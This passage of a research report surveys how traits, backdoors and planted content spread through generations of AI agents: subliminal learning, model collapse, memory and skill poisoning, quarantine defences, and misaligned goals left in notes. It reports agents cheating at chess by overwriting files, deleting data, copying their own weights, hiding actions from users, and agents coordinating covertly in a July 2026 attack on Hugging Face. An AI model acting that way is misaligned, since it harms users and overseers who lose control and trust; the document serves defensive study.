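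LoRA is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning, and Tang and colleagues independently found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. The criticism still limits the claim, because both groups found no transfer at the smaller data sizes when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues also picked the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer, so their figures show what can happen more than what a typical developer should expect. Because transfer depends on the prompt, a student may also pass a test under one instruction and show the trait under another.

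### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues examined which parts of a shared history matter, using families of small models that differ in known ways. Each experiment compared students of a teacher that favored a particular animal with control students trained on ordinary numbers. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control did, and how much higher those students' probabilities typically were than those of their matched controls.

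| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

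All five results are far above chance, so the effect does not require a shared starting point, but it is usually much weaker without one. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general use of language, which a developer would normally avoid.

The results were different when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for text that the student had written. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a model gave no consistent advantage. Some of this transfer is easier to explain, because the teacher's probabilities include those for the word "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. In one test between two sizes of Pythia, excluding animal names from training removed almost all of the transfer.

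A preference can also pass from one model family to another through ordinary prose. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that this is possible when the teacher answers a broad range of questions. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that such answers contain subtle traces of the preference, which readers and models can often identify. Prose that passes a filter may therefore still contain meaningful hints that a student from any family could learn.

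### From favourite animals to agents' habits

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested traits more complex than a love of owls. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, and then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control (9.3%).

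The same researchers passed on a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students that learned from its probabilities on number lists answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for others. Students that learned from sampled numbers alone did so for at most 17.0%, and needed a data set 50 times as large to reach that rate.

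In their last experiment, an agent played chess against a program it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that stored the board. A teacher steered towards cheating produced lists of numbers, and students trained on its probabilities for those lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. None of the controls exceeded 10.9%. The researchers present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, and do not claim to know how often it would happen in commercial training.

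Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied a case closer to that of a successor trained on agents' records. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for 60 safe tasks, such as listing a directory. A filter removed every plan that contained a word such as "delete", "purge" or "wipe", or named a destructive tool. They trained students on the remaining plans and tested them on tasks where deletion was possible but not required, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

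The student's first real action was destructive in 35.5% of cases, compared with 1.2% for the original model. However, some of this increase came from the short, direct style of the plans. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions, reached 6.9%. The researchers then let agents investigate before acting and carried out their commands:

| Model | First action destructive | Episodes in which something was destroyed |
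|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the teacher that used reversible actions | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the teacher that deleted things | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The difference between the last two rows is the best estimate of what the student inherited from the teacher's habit. This estimate is uncertain because three training runs in the first experiment gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The students mostly obeyed explicit bans on deletion, so the inherited habit showed mainly when the instructions left the choice open.

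A language model checked 1,200 filtered plans and found only one more to remove, and transfer did not fall. Dang and colleagues suspect that the filter may even have helped transmit the trait. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deletion-prone teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so the set of tasks that remained depended on the teacher's tendency to delete. Checking plans one at a time cannot reveal such a pattern. This selection effect is probably not the whole explanation, since transfer also occurred in larger models when the filter removed little.

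These findings suggest a further risk for memory stores, because a stored note can be a written instruction like the one Cloud and colleagues used to give their owl teacher its trait. If an agent reads "turn off the certificate check", a student trained on its records of unrelated work might pick up the habit, even after a filter has removed every mention of certificates. The experiments above did not test a note of this kind, and a narrow technical habit may transfer less easily than a love of owls.

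### Model collapse

Training on a predecessor's outputs can do harm even when the predecessor has no bad trait. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024 with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, had it write new text, trained the next generation on that text, and repeated the process. The models first lost rare content and later produced nonsense. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

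The simplest mathematical version replaces the language model with a bell curve. Each generation draws 100 numbers from the previous curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because that mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, the expected variance is slightly too small:

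E[σ<sup>2</sup><sub>t+1</sub>] = (1 − 1/100) E[σ<sup>2</sup><sub>t</sub>].

After 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37% of the original. Most chains keep less than this, with a median of about 13%, because a few chains that keep much more raise the average. The centre of the curve also shifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

Rare cases are the most easily lost. If 1% of the original records show an agent refusing to connect to an impersonating server, a random sample of 100 records has a 37% chance of containing no such case. A model trained only on such a sample would have no example of the refusal, and neither would any later generation trained solely on its outputs.

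### Replacing the old data or adding to it

The decline depends on discarding the old data at every step. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) showed that, in a simple model of prediction, error keeps growing when each generation's outputs replace the earlier data but stays below a fixed limit when they are added to it.

The bell curve shows how large the difference can be. If generation t fits its curve to all the data so far, 100 original numbers plus 100 from each earlier generation, its fit reduces the expected variance by a factor of only 1 − 1/(100t<sup>2</sup>). These losses shrink so fast that their total stays below 2%, however long the chain. A small supply of new original data also helps:

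| What each generation learns from | Expected variance after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| 100 numbers from its predecessor | 37% |
| 90 numbers from its predecessor and 10 new ones from the original source | 95% |
| All the original and generated numbers so far | 98% |

The last method requires more computation with each generation, and the hundredth has to process 10,000 numbers. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues studied a compromise in which the data accumulates but each model trains on a fixed-size sample. Performance declined slowly instead of collapsing.

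Other researchers replied that a stable lineage can still perform worse than a model trained only on original data. In *Strong Model Collapse*, presented in 2025, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues argued that even a small share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the finding about accumulation, which compares a model with its predecessors instead. In a position paper the same year, Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse and argued that the most alarming forecasts assume developers discard their original data.

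It is therefore fairly clear that developers can avoid catastrophic decline by keeping original data, but how much generated data reduces quality is still an open question. Agents' records may degrade less than the text in these models, because they can contain fresh evidence, such as test results and error messages from real software.

### Choices before training on agents' records

Suppose the owner of the payment program wants to train a new coding agent on a year of session records. A student from a different model family than the agents that wrote the records would usually acquire fewer hidden traits, especially from sampled text, but it could still acquire some. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, training on a Llama teacher's plans raised the rate of destructive first actions in Qwen students from 16.2% to 25.5% on average, though one of the three students fell below its starting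 rate. Models with different names can also share an origin, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o do. Whichever family the developer chooses, each generation should start from the original base model, because a student that starts from its predecessor's weights inherits the predecessor's traits directly.

The developer should select records by who wrote them as well as by what they contain. This means first testing the old agents for unsafe habits and excluding all work by any that fail. If the software logged which notes each agent had read, the developer can also exclude every session that loaded the certificate note, including sessions on unrelated work. A keyword filter still helps because it prevents plain imitation, but the developer should check which tasks it removes. If it removes nearly all the records of one kind of task, a trusted agent or a person could redo those tasks.

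Each training run should include original material, such as code written by people and records whose results someone has checked, and should deliberately retain rare safety cases. The bell-curve figures do not establish what share of a real model's training data should be original. Because they concern lost variety, they also do not show that original data would dilute a teacher's hidden trait. Adding more of the teacher's outputs may strengthen the trait, as Feng and colleagues found with number lists.

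Reading the data cannot replace testing the student. Useful tests would include:

- ambiguous tasks in which a harmful action is possible but not required, with the commands actually carried out in a safe copy of the system;
- the exact opening instructions that the agent will have in use, and several others;
- indirect tasks, because Feng and colleagues found that direct questions can miss most of the transfer;
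- traits related to the one that caused concern, such as skipping other security checks;
- several training runs, and a control student trained on a well-behaved teacher's records in the same format.

Cloud and colleagues warn that a model which only pretends to be aligned may behave well when tested, so they recommend looking beyond behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes one way to do this. The method compares the changes that LoRA training made to the student with directions that represent words in the base model, and so identifies acquired traits without needing the training data.

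## Stopping planted content from spreading down a lineage

An attacker can influence a line of agents without access to a model's training by planting one entry in a memory store. That entry can affect every agent that reads it, and some of those agents may write new entries that repeat it. Deleting the original then leaves the copies in place.

### Persistence and propagation

Suppose an attacker posts the advice to turn off the certificate check on a web forum, and a coding agent saves it as a note. If the note stays in the store and later agents keep reading it, that is persistence. If a later agent follows the advice and then writes a new note or skill that contains it, that is propagation. (A child that receives its parent's whole memory gets the planted note too, without any agent writing anything.)

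Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured both in *MemoryDojo*. They gave agents series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, planted one malicious instruction in something each agent read during the first task, and did not interfere again. Whenever the memory system retrieved planted content in a later task, they checked whether it came from the original entries or from entries written since. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems.

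| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved planted content | Share of these with only original entries | Share with at least one newer entry | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 60% | 40% | 21% |
| Memora | 86% | 62% | 38% | 20% |
| Letta | 65% | 77% | 23% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 78% | 22% | 8% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 82% | 18% | 8% |

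Most of the exposure came from persistence, but planted content spread in every system. When the researchers used an automatic method to make the planted text more effective, newer entries appeared in 37% to 63% of retrievals. A well-filled memory gave some protection, because planted content had to compete with ordinary entries. With about 48 ordinary conversations already stored, agents did what the attacker wanted in at most 5.3% of later tasks. Even then, 45% of runs with Memora included at least one such task.

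A repair that stops planted content from persisting may not stop it from spreading. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 80% of attacks that worked through a skill continued after researchers deleted the original records, so a repair must also trace the copies derived from them. Blocking the harmful action may not be enough either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw in which a filter could stop the harmful command while the agent kept the planted material and passed it to other agents. Such an agent seems safe but could do harm later if someone gave it wider permissions. Preventing agents from writing to their permanent settings stopped the infection completely in those tests.

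### How outside material enters a store

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four general routes into an agent's memory:

- The agent reads a document that contains an instruction to save something, and obeys it.
- The agent has standing orders to save useful information, and a false claim looks useful.
- The model condenses a long conversation, and its summary keeps outside material along with everything else.
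- The agent turns a finished task into a skill, including a harmful step that it picked up on the way.

All four work because a language model reads the user's request, web pages and old notes as one text, and cannot reliably tell who wrote which part. The instructions about what to save are often vague, and many systems store whatever the model chooses without checking it. In tests on OpenClaw and Hermes, about half of the attacks got their content into the store.

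Public skill libraries give planted content a more direct route into a lineage. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 98,380 skills on public marketplaces that found 157 deliberately malicious ones.

Checking text before an agent stores it often fails, because a planted falsehood can look like any other statement. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in ordinary documents but blocked none of 360 planted memories. Detection is even harder after an agent rewrites the text. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) points out that when an agent summarises a web page in its own words, the note no longer shows that it came from outside.

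### Agents that copy harmful skills

Wu and colleagues studied propagation in coding agents that write their own skills. Their basic experiment worked as follows:

1. They added eight harmful skills to a library of 232 ordinary ones.
2. For each of 153 real software problems, a search program showed the agent the five skills whose descriptions best matched the problem.
3. The agent worked on the problem and wrote a new skill.
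4. The researchers checked whether the new skill contained the planted material.

The agents could read the planted skills but not run them, so every infection came from copying. All harmful code ran in a sealed environment with fake passwords.

The six models wrote infected skills in 20.3% to 41.8% of the tasks, or 31 to 64 new skills each. Including the eight that the researchers had planted, the number of infected skills grew to between 4.9 and 9.0 times the original. When the researchers removed the harmful material from the eight skills, agents copied from them in only 0.7% to 13.7% of tasks. The search program returned at least one planted skill in 78.4% of tasks for every model, so the models differed only in how often they then copied from it, which ranged from 26% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

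The researchers had surrounded the harmful code with material that encouraged copying. When that material was removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still copied the code in 11.1% of tasks. An agent that uses old skills as templates for new ones can therefore spread harmful code that was not designed to spread.

The headline rates probably overstate the danger for coding agents in general. The researchers chose problems for which such skills were relevant, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell from 41.8% on those problems to 25.8% across all 500 in the benchmark. The agents also had to write a new skill for every task, which creates more opportunities for copying than reusing existing skills would. But the attack worked about as well on two widely used coding agents, OpenHands and Claude Code, when they ran on the same model.

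The researchers tested whether an infection could survive a clean-up by deleting the eight originals after the first round and continuing for five more. In each round they replaced half of the library with skills the agents had just written. Three of the six models stayed infected. The share of tasks that produced an infected skill rose from 34.6% to 68% with Qwen3-Coder-Next, rose by about five points with Gemma 4, and fell only slightly with Devstral Small 2. It halved with GPT-OSS-120B and fell almost to zero with MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

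### The reproduction number

Wu and colleagues explain the spread with a branching process, a model that epidemiologists also use. It follows one bad entry through one round. Let q be the number of times that agents retrieve the entry in that round, and c the probability that an agent copies the harmful material after retrieving it. The entry then gives rise to cq new bad entries on average. If each new entry survives into the next round with probability φ, the average number that survive is

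R = c × q × φ.

This is the reproduction number. If all bad entries behave alike and R stays the same, Z<sub>0</sub> bad entries lead to RZ<sub>0</sub> after one round and R<sup>2</sup>Z<sub>0</sub> after two. After t rounds the expected number is

Z<sub>t</sub> = Z<sub>0</sub>R<sup>t</sup>.

For example, suppose agents copy after 60% of retrievals, retrieve each bad entry twice per round, and lose 10% of new entries before the next round. Then R = 0.6 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and eight bad entries become an expected 8 × 1.08<sup>5</sup>, or about 12, after five rounds. If the developer halves the copying rate, R falls to 0.54 and the expected number of bad entries after five rounds is 0.37. The chance that any remain is at most this expected number, or 37%. Because the three factors multiply, halving retrieval or survival would have the same effect.

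A reproduction number above one makes growth possible but not certain. If the number of surviving copies per entry follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.08, there is about a 29% chance that all eight lines eventually die out.

The calculation assumes that old entries disappear after each round. If an old entry instead stays with probability s, the number of bad entries is multiplied by s + R each round. With s = 0.5, halving the copying rate gives 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04, so bad entries still increase by 4% each round. In a store that never deletes anything, any copying adds to the total. A developer therefore has to remove the bad entries already in the store as well as reduce copying.

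The same reasoning applies to agents that infect one another directly. According to *Mind Viruses* (2026), if each contact infects another agent with probability p, the infection tends to grow when each agent meets more than 1/p others. In one of its examples, p is 16%, so each agent would have to meet more than about six others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that agents infected early each passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others, and that this reproduction number fell below one as uninfected agents ran out. An early estimate of the number can therefore be misleading.

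### Where the prediction failed

Wu and colleagues estimated the three factors for each model from the first round, then compared the predicted R with what happened after they removed the originals.

| Model | Copying rate, c | Retrievals per round, q | Survival, φ | Predicted R | Observed growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.442 | 18.25 | 0.910 | 7.33 | 1.15 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 0.517 | 16.68 | 0.760 | 6.55 | 0.98 |
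| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.450 | 12.30 | 0.995 | 5.51 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.317 | 18.50 | 0.758 | 4.44 | 1.04 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.308 | 5.86 | 0.984 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.200 | 6.54 | 0.993 | 1.30 | 0.87 |

The formula predicted growth for all six models, but the infection grew in only two. Some of the gap between predicted and observed growth was inevitable, because observed growth is the change in the share of tasks that produce an infected skill, and that share cannot exceed 100%. Qwen3-Coder-Next's share could therefore have grown by a factor of at most 1.24 per round. This limit doesn't explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro's infection shrank by more than half each round when the formula predicted rapid growth.

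The error came from q. To estimate it, the researchers put one infected skill at a time into the original library and counted how many tasks it was retrieved for. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's skills averaged 12.3 tasks each. But in the experiment, the agent was also adding other new skills to the library, and only five skills could appear for each task. Infected skills from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7 appeared in none of the 765 tasks after the first round, while those from the other four models appeared between 287 and 741 times.

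Wu and colleagues attribute this to crowding. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to write skills for narrow tasks, so its skills competed for the same few places. Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 wrote general-purpose skills that kept appearing on unrelated tasks. The researchers did not establish exactly which skills displaced the infected ones. For the four models whose infected skills kept appearing, they ruled out a fall in copying as the explanation, because these models copied their own infected skills at least as often as the planted ones.

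How often a model copies planted content is therefore a poor measure of risk by itself. A developer would need to count how often agents retrieve derived entries in the working library, because measuring each entry alone can greatly overestimate its reach. Crowding is also an unreliable defence, since a change in the tasks or the search program could lead agents to retrieve old infected skills again.

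### Lowering the copying rate

Wu and colleagues propose two defences. One lowers c by adding to the agent's permanent prompt a warning that retrieved code may contain parts falsely presented as compulsory, and an instruction to write only the code the task needs.

With the instruction, the infection rate fell to 1.8% or less for all six models on two sets of software problems, and none of the harmful code contacted the researchers' test server. On another set of 15 tasks, one model still produced one infected skill (6.7%). If retrieval stayed the same, an infection rate of 1.3% for Qwen3-Coder-Next would mean a copying rate of about 1.7%, which would lower the model's R predicted by the formula from 7.33 to about 0.28.

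The instruction also reduced the copying of useful code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied harmless helper functions in 2.0% of tasks with the instruction, compared with 13.7% without it, and the drop was smaller for the other models. No model completed significantly fewer tasks. However, the researchers counted a task as complete if the agent submitted a solution within 15 steps, even an incorrect one, so the instruction could have made solutions worse without affecting this measure.

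Paraphrases of the instruction worked, but a general warning to be careful left DeepSeek-V4-Pro's infection rate at about 31%. The full instruction held infections to at most 1.3% of tasks against several attacks that the researchers rewrote to evade it. They did not test an attacker who had read the exact instruction and designed an attack against it. The same team built both the attack and the defence, so independent tests with other kinds of planted content would provide stronger evidence.

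### Quarantine for skills that agents write

The other defence lowers q. The developer divides the library into a quarantined part and an approved part. Everything an agent writes goes into quarantine, and agents can retrieve skills only from the approved part. A curator, either a person or a trusted review process, can approve a skill by adding a digital signature that agents cannot forge. The signature covers the whole skill, so any later change to the skill invalidates the signature. The curator records approved skills in a separate log that no one else can write to.

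While an infected skill stays in quarantine, q is zero and so is R, however likely the model is to copy it. Wu and colleagues proved this but did not test it experimentally. The proof assumes that agents cannot obtain the signing key or persuade the curator to sign their work. It also assumes that quarantined text cannot reach later agents another way, such as through error messages, old conversations or summaries. Many real systems would need changes to meet that last condition.

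Quarantine stops an infection from spreading but doesn't prevent the first one. If the curator wrongly approves a harmful skill, the skill can still infect each agent that reads it, although the resulting copies go no further. An agent can also run its own infected code before the code reaches quarantine. One test used a simpler filter that rejected harmful skills when agents tried to store them. No infected skill entered the library, but in 49 of 153 tasks, code had already sent data to the researchers' test server. The developer therefore needs to limit what newly written code can do when it first runs.

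The main drawback is slower learning, because agents cannot build on each other's new skills until someone reviews them. This removes much of the reason for letting agents write skills. Human review is as hard to scale for skills as it is for shared notes, and faster review would probably let more mistakes through. If the curator wrongly approves a share e of the infected skills, the reproduction number R becomes e × c × q × φ. In the earlier example, a curator who misses one infected skill in ten would reduce R from 1.08 to 0.108, far below one. The infected skills the curator misses would carry a signature that makes them look safe.

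Software can do part of the curator's work by checking where an entry came from. *Forget to Improve* (2026) found that checking an entry's origin before admitting it kept the success rate of planted entries near zero on small models, compared with about 60% to 80% without the check. The check was less effective when attackers forged the origin. In *Utility Under Attack*, a system that admitted every entry but ranked trusted sources higher did no better than one with no defence. Refusing suspect entries may therefore be safer than ranking them low, though the two results come from different systems and attacks. Both defences need the record of origin to survive when an agent rewrites an entry.

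Defences also affect ordinary work when there is no attack. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four of them on long, harmless conversations. Using all four together increased the number of tokens by 4.5%, and none caused a measurable loss of accuracy. One defence asked a model to drop untrustworthy memories before the agent answered. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and a reviewer who checked a sample of 50 decisions found no good reason for 48 of them. Bhowmik's provenance check had nothing to reject because every message counted as the user's own, so its effect on ordinary work in real use is still unknown.

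### A harmful skill from valid experiences

An attacker can also influence a skill by choosing the experiences an agent learns it from. *MemForm* (2026) distinguishes planting an entry directly from manipulating the evidence that an agent learns from. For example, an attacker who controls which session records a model reads when it writes a lesson could select 15 projects that each connected only to a local test server with a home-made certificate. In each one, turning off the certificate check was reasonable and the tests passed. A model that reads only these records, all of them true, may draw the dangerous lesson that it should turn off the check whenever a connection fails.

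Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested an attack of this kind in *SkillPoison*. The attacker picked up to 15 successful records in which a certain behaviour was valid. The attacker could add explanatory notes to these records but could not change the actions, results or checks. A model then turned the records into a skill. The researchers used two systems for writing skills, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, and three sets of test questions: HANS (judging whether one sentence follows from another), PAWS (judging whether two sentences mean the same) and DS-1000 (writing data-analysis code).

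| System and test | Accuracy without the attack | Accuracy with the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill, HANS | 94.0% | 24.0% | 73.7% |
| AutoSkill, PAWS | 80.0% | 57.6% | 17.9% |
| AutoSkill, DS-1000 | 53.6% | 44.1% | 30.6% |
| Trace2Skill, HANS | 92.0% | 13.0% | 71.1% |
| Trace2Skill, PAWS | 78.6% | 3.8% | 95.7% |
| Trace2Skill, DS-1000 | 53.6% | 36.0% | 36.6% |

The attack success rate counts the errors that the researchers could attribute to the chosen behaviour. The paper's abstract gives only the highest figure, 95.71%, but the other five range from 17.9% to 73.7%. All these results come from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

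The attack succeeded more often when there were more records in favour of a behaviour. On PAWS with Trace2Skill, it succeeded 23.5% of the time with five records, 73.5% with ten and 95.7% with fifteen. Repetition seems to have led the model to treat the behaviour as useful everywhere.

However, the records were not always enough on their own. The attack also included notes that attributed each success to the chosen behaviour, and a further step that organised the records to reinforce that link across different types of task. Removing either the notes or this step on HANS with AutoSkill returned accuracy to 96%. On PAWS, accuracy rose to about 90%, higher than without any attack. The experiment therefore shows that valid records can produce a harmful skill when someone also controls how the model interprets them. It gives weaker evidence that careful selection of records alone would do so.

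An instruction against copying suspicious code would probably not help here, because the records contain no harmful code. Quarantine gives the curator a chance to catch the finished skill, but checking each record behind it would reveal nothing wrong, so the curator has to test the skill on cases where it should not apply.

Developers can also make such a skill less likely by choosing the records themselves and including cases where the opposite action was right. In an example from *MemForm*, one record describes merging two customer-service requests as duplicates because their account and order numbers matched, while another describes keeping two requests separate because the numbers differed. A model that sees both records has the evidence to learn that it should merge requests only when the numbers match. Limiting how many records can come from one source would make it harder for an outsider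 to make the records one-sided. This limit would not help when the agents' own experience is one-sided, or when an agent passes a harmful goal to its successors without an attacker's involvement.

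## Recognising goals that an agent leaves for its successors

An agent can leave its own goal in a memory store. Suppose a coding agent decides, without anyone asking, that a payment program should stop using some third-party code. It has no permission to change the program in this session, so it writes a note telling later agents to remove the code as soon as they can. A successor with permission reads the note during an unrelated job and removes the code.

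The developer's own agent wrote the note in an ordinary session and meant what it wrote, and no outsider touched the store. The note is therefore neither an honest error nor planted content. Because its provenance is legitimate, the successor treats it as part of the project's history, like the notes about which tests fail and which server is slow. But the provenance does not show whether anyone in charge of the project wanted the code removed.

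In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) call an agent misaligned if it pursues a goal that its operator or user did not request and would not endorse. They studied misaligned agents that write such a goal down because they cannot act on it yet. Unlike a trait that a student model picks up in training, the goal passes to later agents as text, so a person can read and delete it.

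### An experiment with artificial goals

Each run of the experiment had two sessions:

1. The researchers gave an agent permanent instructions that made it misaligned, along with an ordinary task. The agent could write notes for later sessions, but it could not take the action that its goal required.
2. A new agent on the same model received those notes, neutral instructions and an unrelated task. This time the action was possible.

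A run succeeded only if the first agent wrote the goal down and the second carried it out. A language model judged whether a note contained the goal by comparing it with notes that an ordinary agent had written on the same task. Software checked whether the second agent took one particular action.

The researchers built 20 scenarios. In half, the goal was plainly harmful, such as deleting an organisation's only off-site backup. In the other half, it was wrong because of the circumstances. For example, one email assistant softened a message its user had told it to send word for word. The dangerous tools only appeared to work, so nobody was harmed.

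The study tested eleven models, but a provider's safety filter blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios for Claude Fable 5, so the overall rates cover the other ten models.

| First agent's instructions | Overall success | Range across models | Plainly harmful goals | Goals wrong in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal stated | 58% | 21% to 85% | 48% | 68% |
| Values only | 18% | 4% to 62% | 14% | 22% |
| Neutral | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

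In the first row, the instructions described the action and sometimes hinted that the agent should carry the goal into later sessions, so the 58% partly measures how well models follow instructions. The second row is more informative because those instructions described only what the agent believed and cared about, for example that its continued operation was essential to its users. The model had to work out what to do and realise that it could leave a note.

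Neither rate measures how often ordinary agents would do this, because an automatic search tried many versions of the instructions for each model and scenario and kept the one that worked best. Das and colleagues claim only that such inheritance can happen. A low rate for a model may mean only that the search found no effective instructions for it. The researchers also did not test whether misalignment that a model acquires in training would behave the same way.

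The neutral runs are the best evidence about ordinary behaviour. They used the same tasks, tools and memory, and no agent ever pursued the goal. In one scenario, an agent at a bank handled a customer whose move abroad had triggered a fraud alert. With neutral instructions in both sessions, Gemini 3.1 Pro investigated her case and cleared her in all eight runs. When the first agent was misaligned, its successor froze her account and reported her for fraud in seven of eight runs. If all 200 combinations of model and scenario had eight neutral runs, zero cases in 1,600 runs would put the true rate in these scenarios below about 0.2%. That limit is somewhat too low, because repeated runs of one scenario are not fully independent.

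To estimate the risk in real use, a developer would need to multiply the share of sessions in which an agent forms such a goal and cannot act on it by the chance that a successor then carries it out. The experiment covers only the second of these. If one session in 10,000 produced such a goal and successors carried out 18% of them, about one session in 56,000 would lead to the unwanted action. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, and the calculation assumes one successor per note, although a note in a shared store may reach hundreds.

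### How long the goal lasts

In the basic experiment, the successor read the note straight away. Das and colleagues also tested ten pairings of a model and a scenario with up to 100 unrelated sessions in between. These sessions could add notes to the memory but not delete any. After every ten sessions, the researchers gave the memory to eight new successors and counted how many took the unwanted action.

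In eight of the pairings the memory grew substantially, and in five of those eight the goal remained almost as effective after 100 sessions as at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 still acted on it nearly every time, although the memory by then held about 58 kilobytes of other notes. In the remaining three it lost its force:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro inherited a plan to copy the agent's own weights to a computer outside its operator's control. In the eleventh session, an agent added a warning that the plan was malicious and that nobody should attempt it.
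- Claude Haiku 4.5 inherited a plan to decrypt customers' keys. The agent in the first intervening session compared the instruction with what it could see in its environment, and marked it as inconsistent or planted.
- GPT-5 Mini inherited the plan to delete the backup. No agent rejected this plan, but successors acted on it less often as other notes piled up.

These were the three most harmful goals in the test, so successors may find it easier to reject a goal when the harm is obvious. The evidence is thin because each scenario used a different model, and differences between the models could explain the result instead. The test also only allowed agents to add notes. Real systems often consolidate their memories, which might remove such a goal or the details that would help a successor recognise it.

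A goal can also pass to a different model. In half of the pairs the researchers tested, changing the successor's model left the success rate the same or raised it. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out one harmful goal in one of eight runs when a misaligned copy of itself had written the notes, and in five of eight when GPT-5 Mini had. In another scenario, it went from two of eight runs to all eight when the notes came from Gemini 3.6 Flash. With so few runs, the first difference could be chance, but the second is less likely to be. A model that rarely leaves such goals may therefore still act on one it inherits. A developer who replaces an old model with a safer one should also review the notes the old model left.

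The successors attempted the action in 72% of runs when they had the opportunity and in 32% when they did not, which looks more like obeying a note than patiently pursuing a plan. In 53% of the successful runs with a stated goal, the successor didn't mention the action to the user. That may also be obedience, since some of the goals included keeping quiet. Either way, a developer cannot rely on the successor to report what it did.

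Screening notes before storage or removing the memory tool lowered the success rate but did not reduce it to zero.

### The agents' message board of July 2026

In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but the agents left one another messages in a piece of shared software. Unlike the agents in the experiment, they had no instructions designed to make them misaligned.

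In its own report on the incident, OpenAI traces the habit back to an earlier note, written on 12 May by an agent in training that asked whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents began finding such notes the next day, and agents went on to write their own. OpenAI found that in training, agents often wrote their first notes as a memory aid for themselves or to test a system. Later agents found these notes and sometimes inferred that others were present and that they could work together. Agents can therefore start passing information to their successors without anyone having designed a way for them to do it.

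OpenAI replaced the shared software on 6 July, which erased everything the agents had written there. Two days later, agents in a new round of tests set up another message board. OpenAI believes training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, which would explain why it continued after the messages were erased.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the most detailed account of what agents did with the messages in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, most of them from 8 to 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

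One exchange closely resembles the hand-overs in earlier sections. The agent that had started the main board sent its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. In METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, the newcomer called the first agent its predecessor and decided not to inspect a piece of code because the predecessor had confirmed that this was already done. The newcomer then organised the work of hundreds of other agents. Nine of 30 runs that the investigators picked at random included assignments that originated with the newcomer.

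Agents also passed on requests. METR suggests that some agents may have taken these as instructions. A researcher told the investigators that training to collaborate could explain why, but they did not look into this. When other agents wanted one agent to give up its own task for the group's benefit, it reasoned, "We should obey collective." Another agent judged the activity around Hugging Face to be malicious and refused to take part.

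Most agents seem to have had their own reasons for joining the attack. METR used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Of the 100, 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, while 97 were interested in the program that scored their work. The investigators did not check the classifications in detail. They relied on AI agents to read most of the material and expect that some errors remain.

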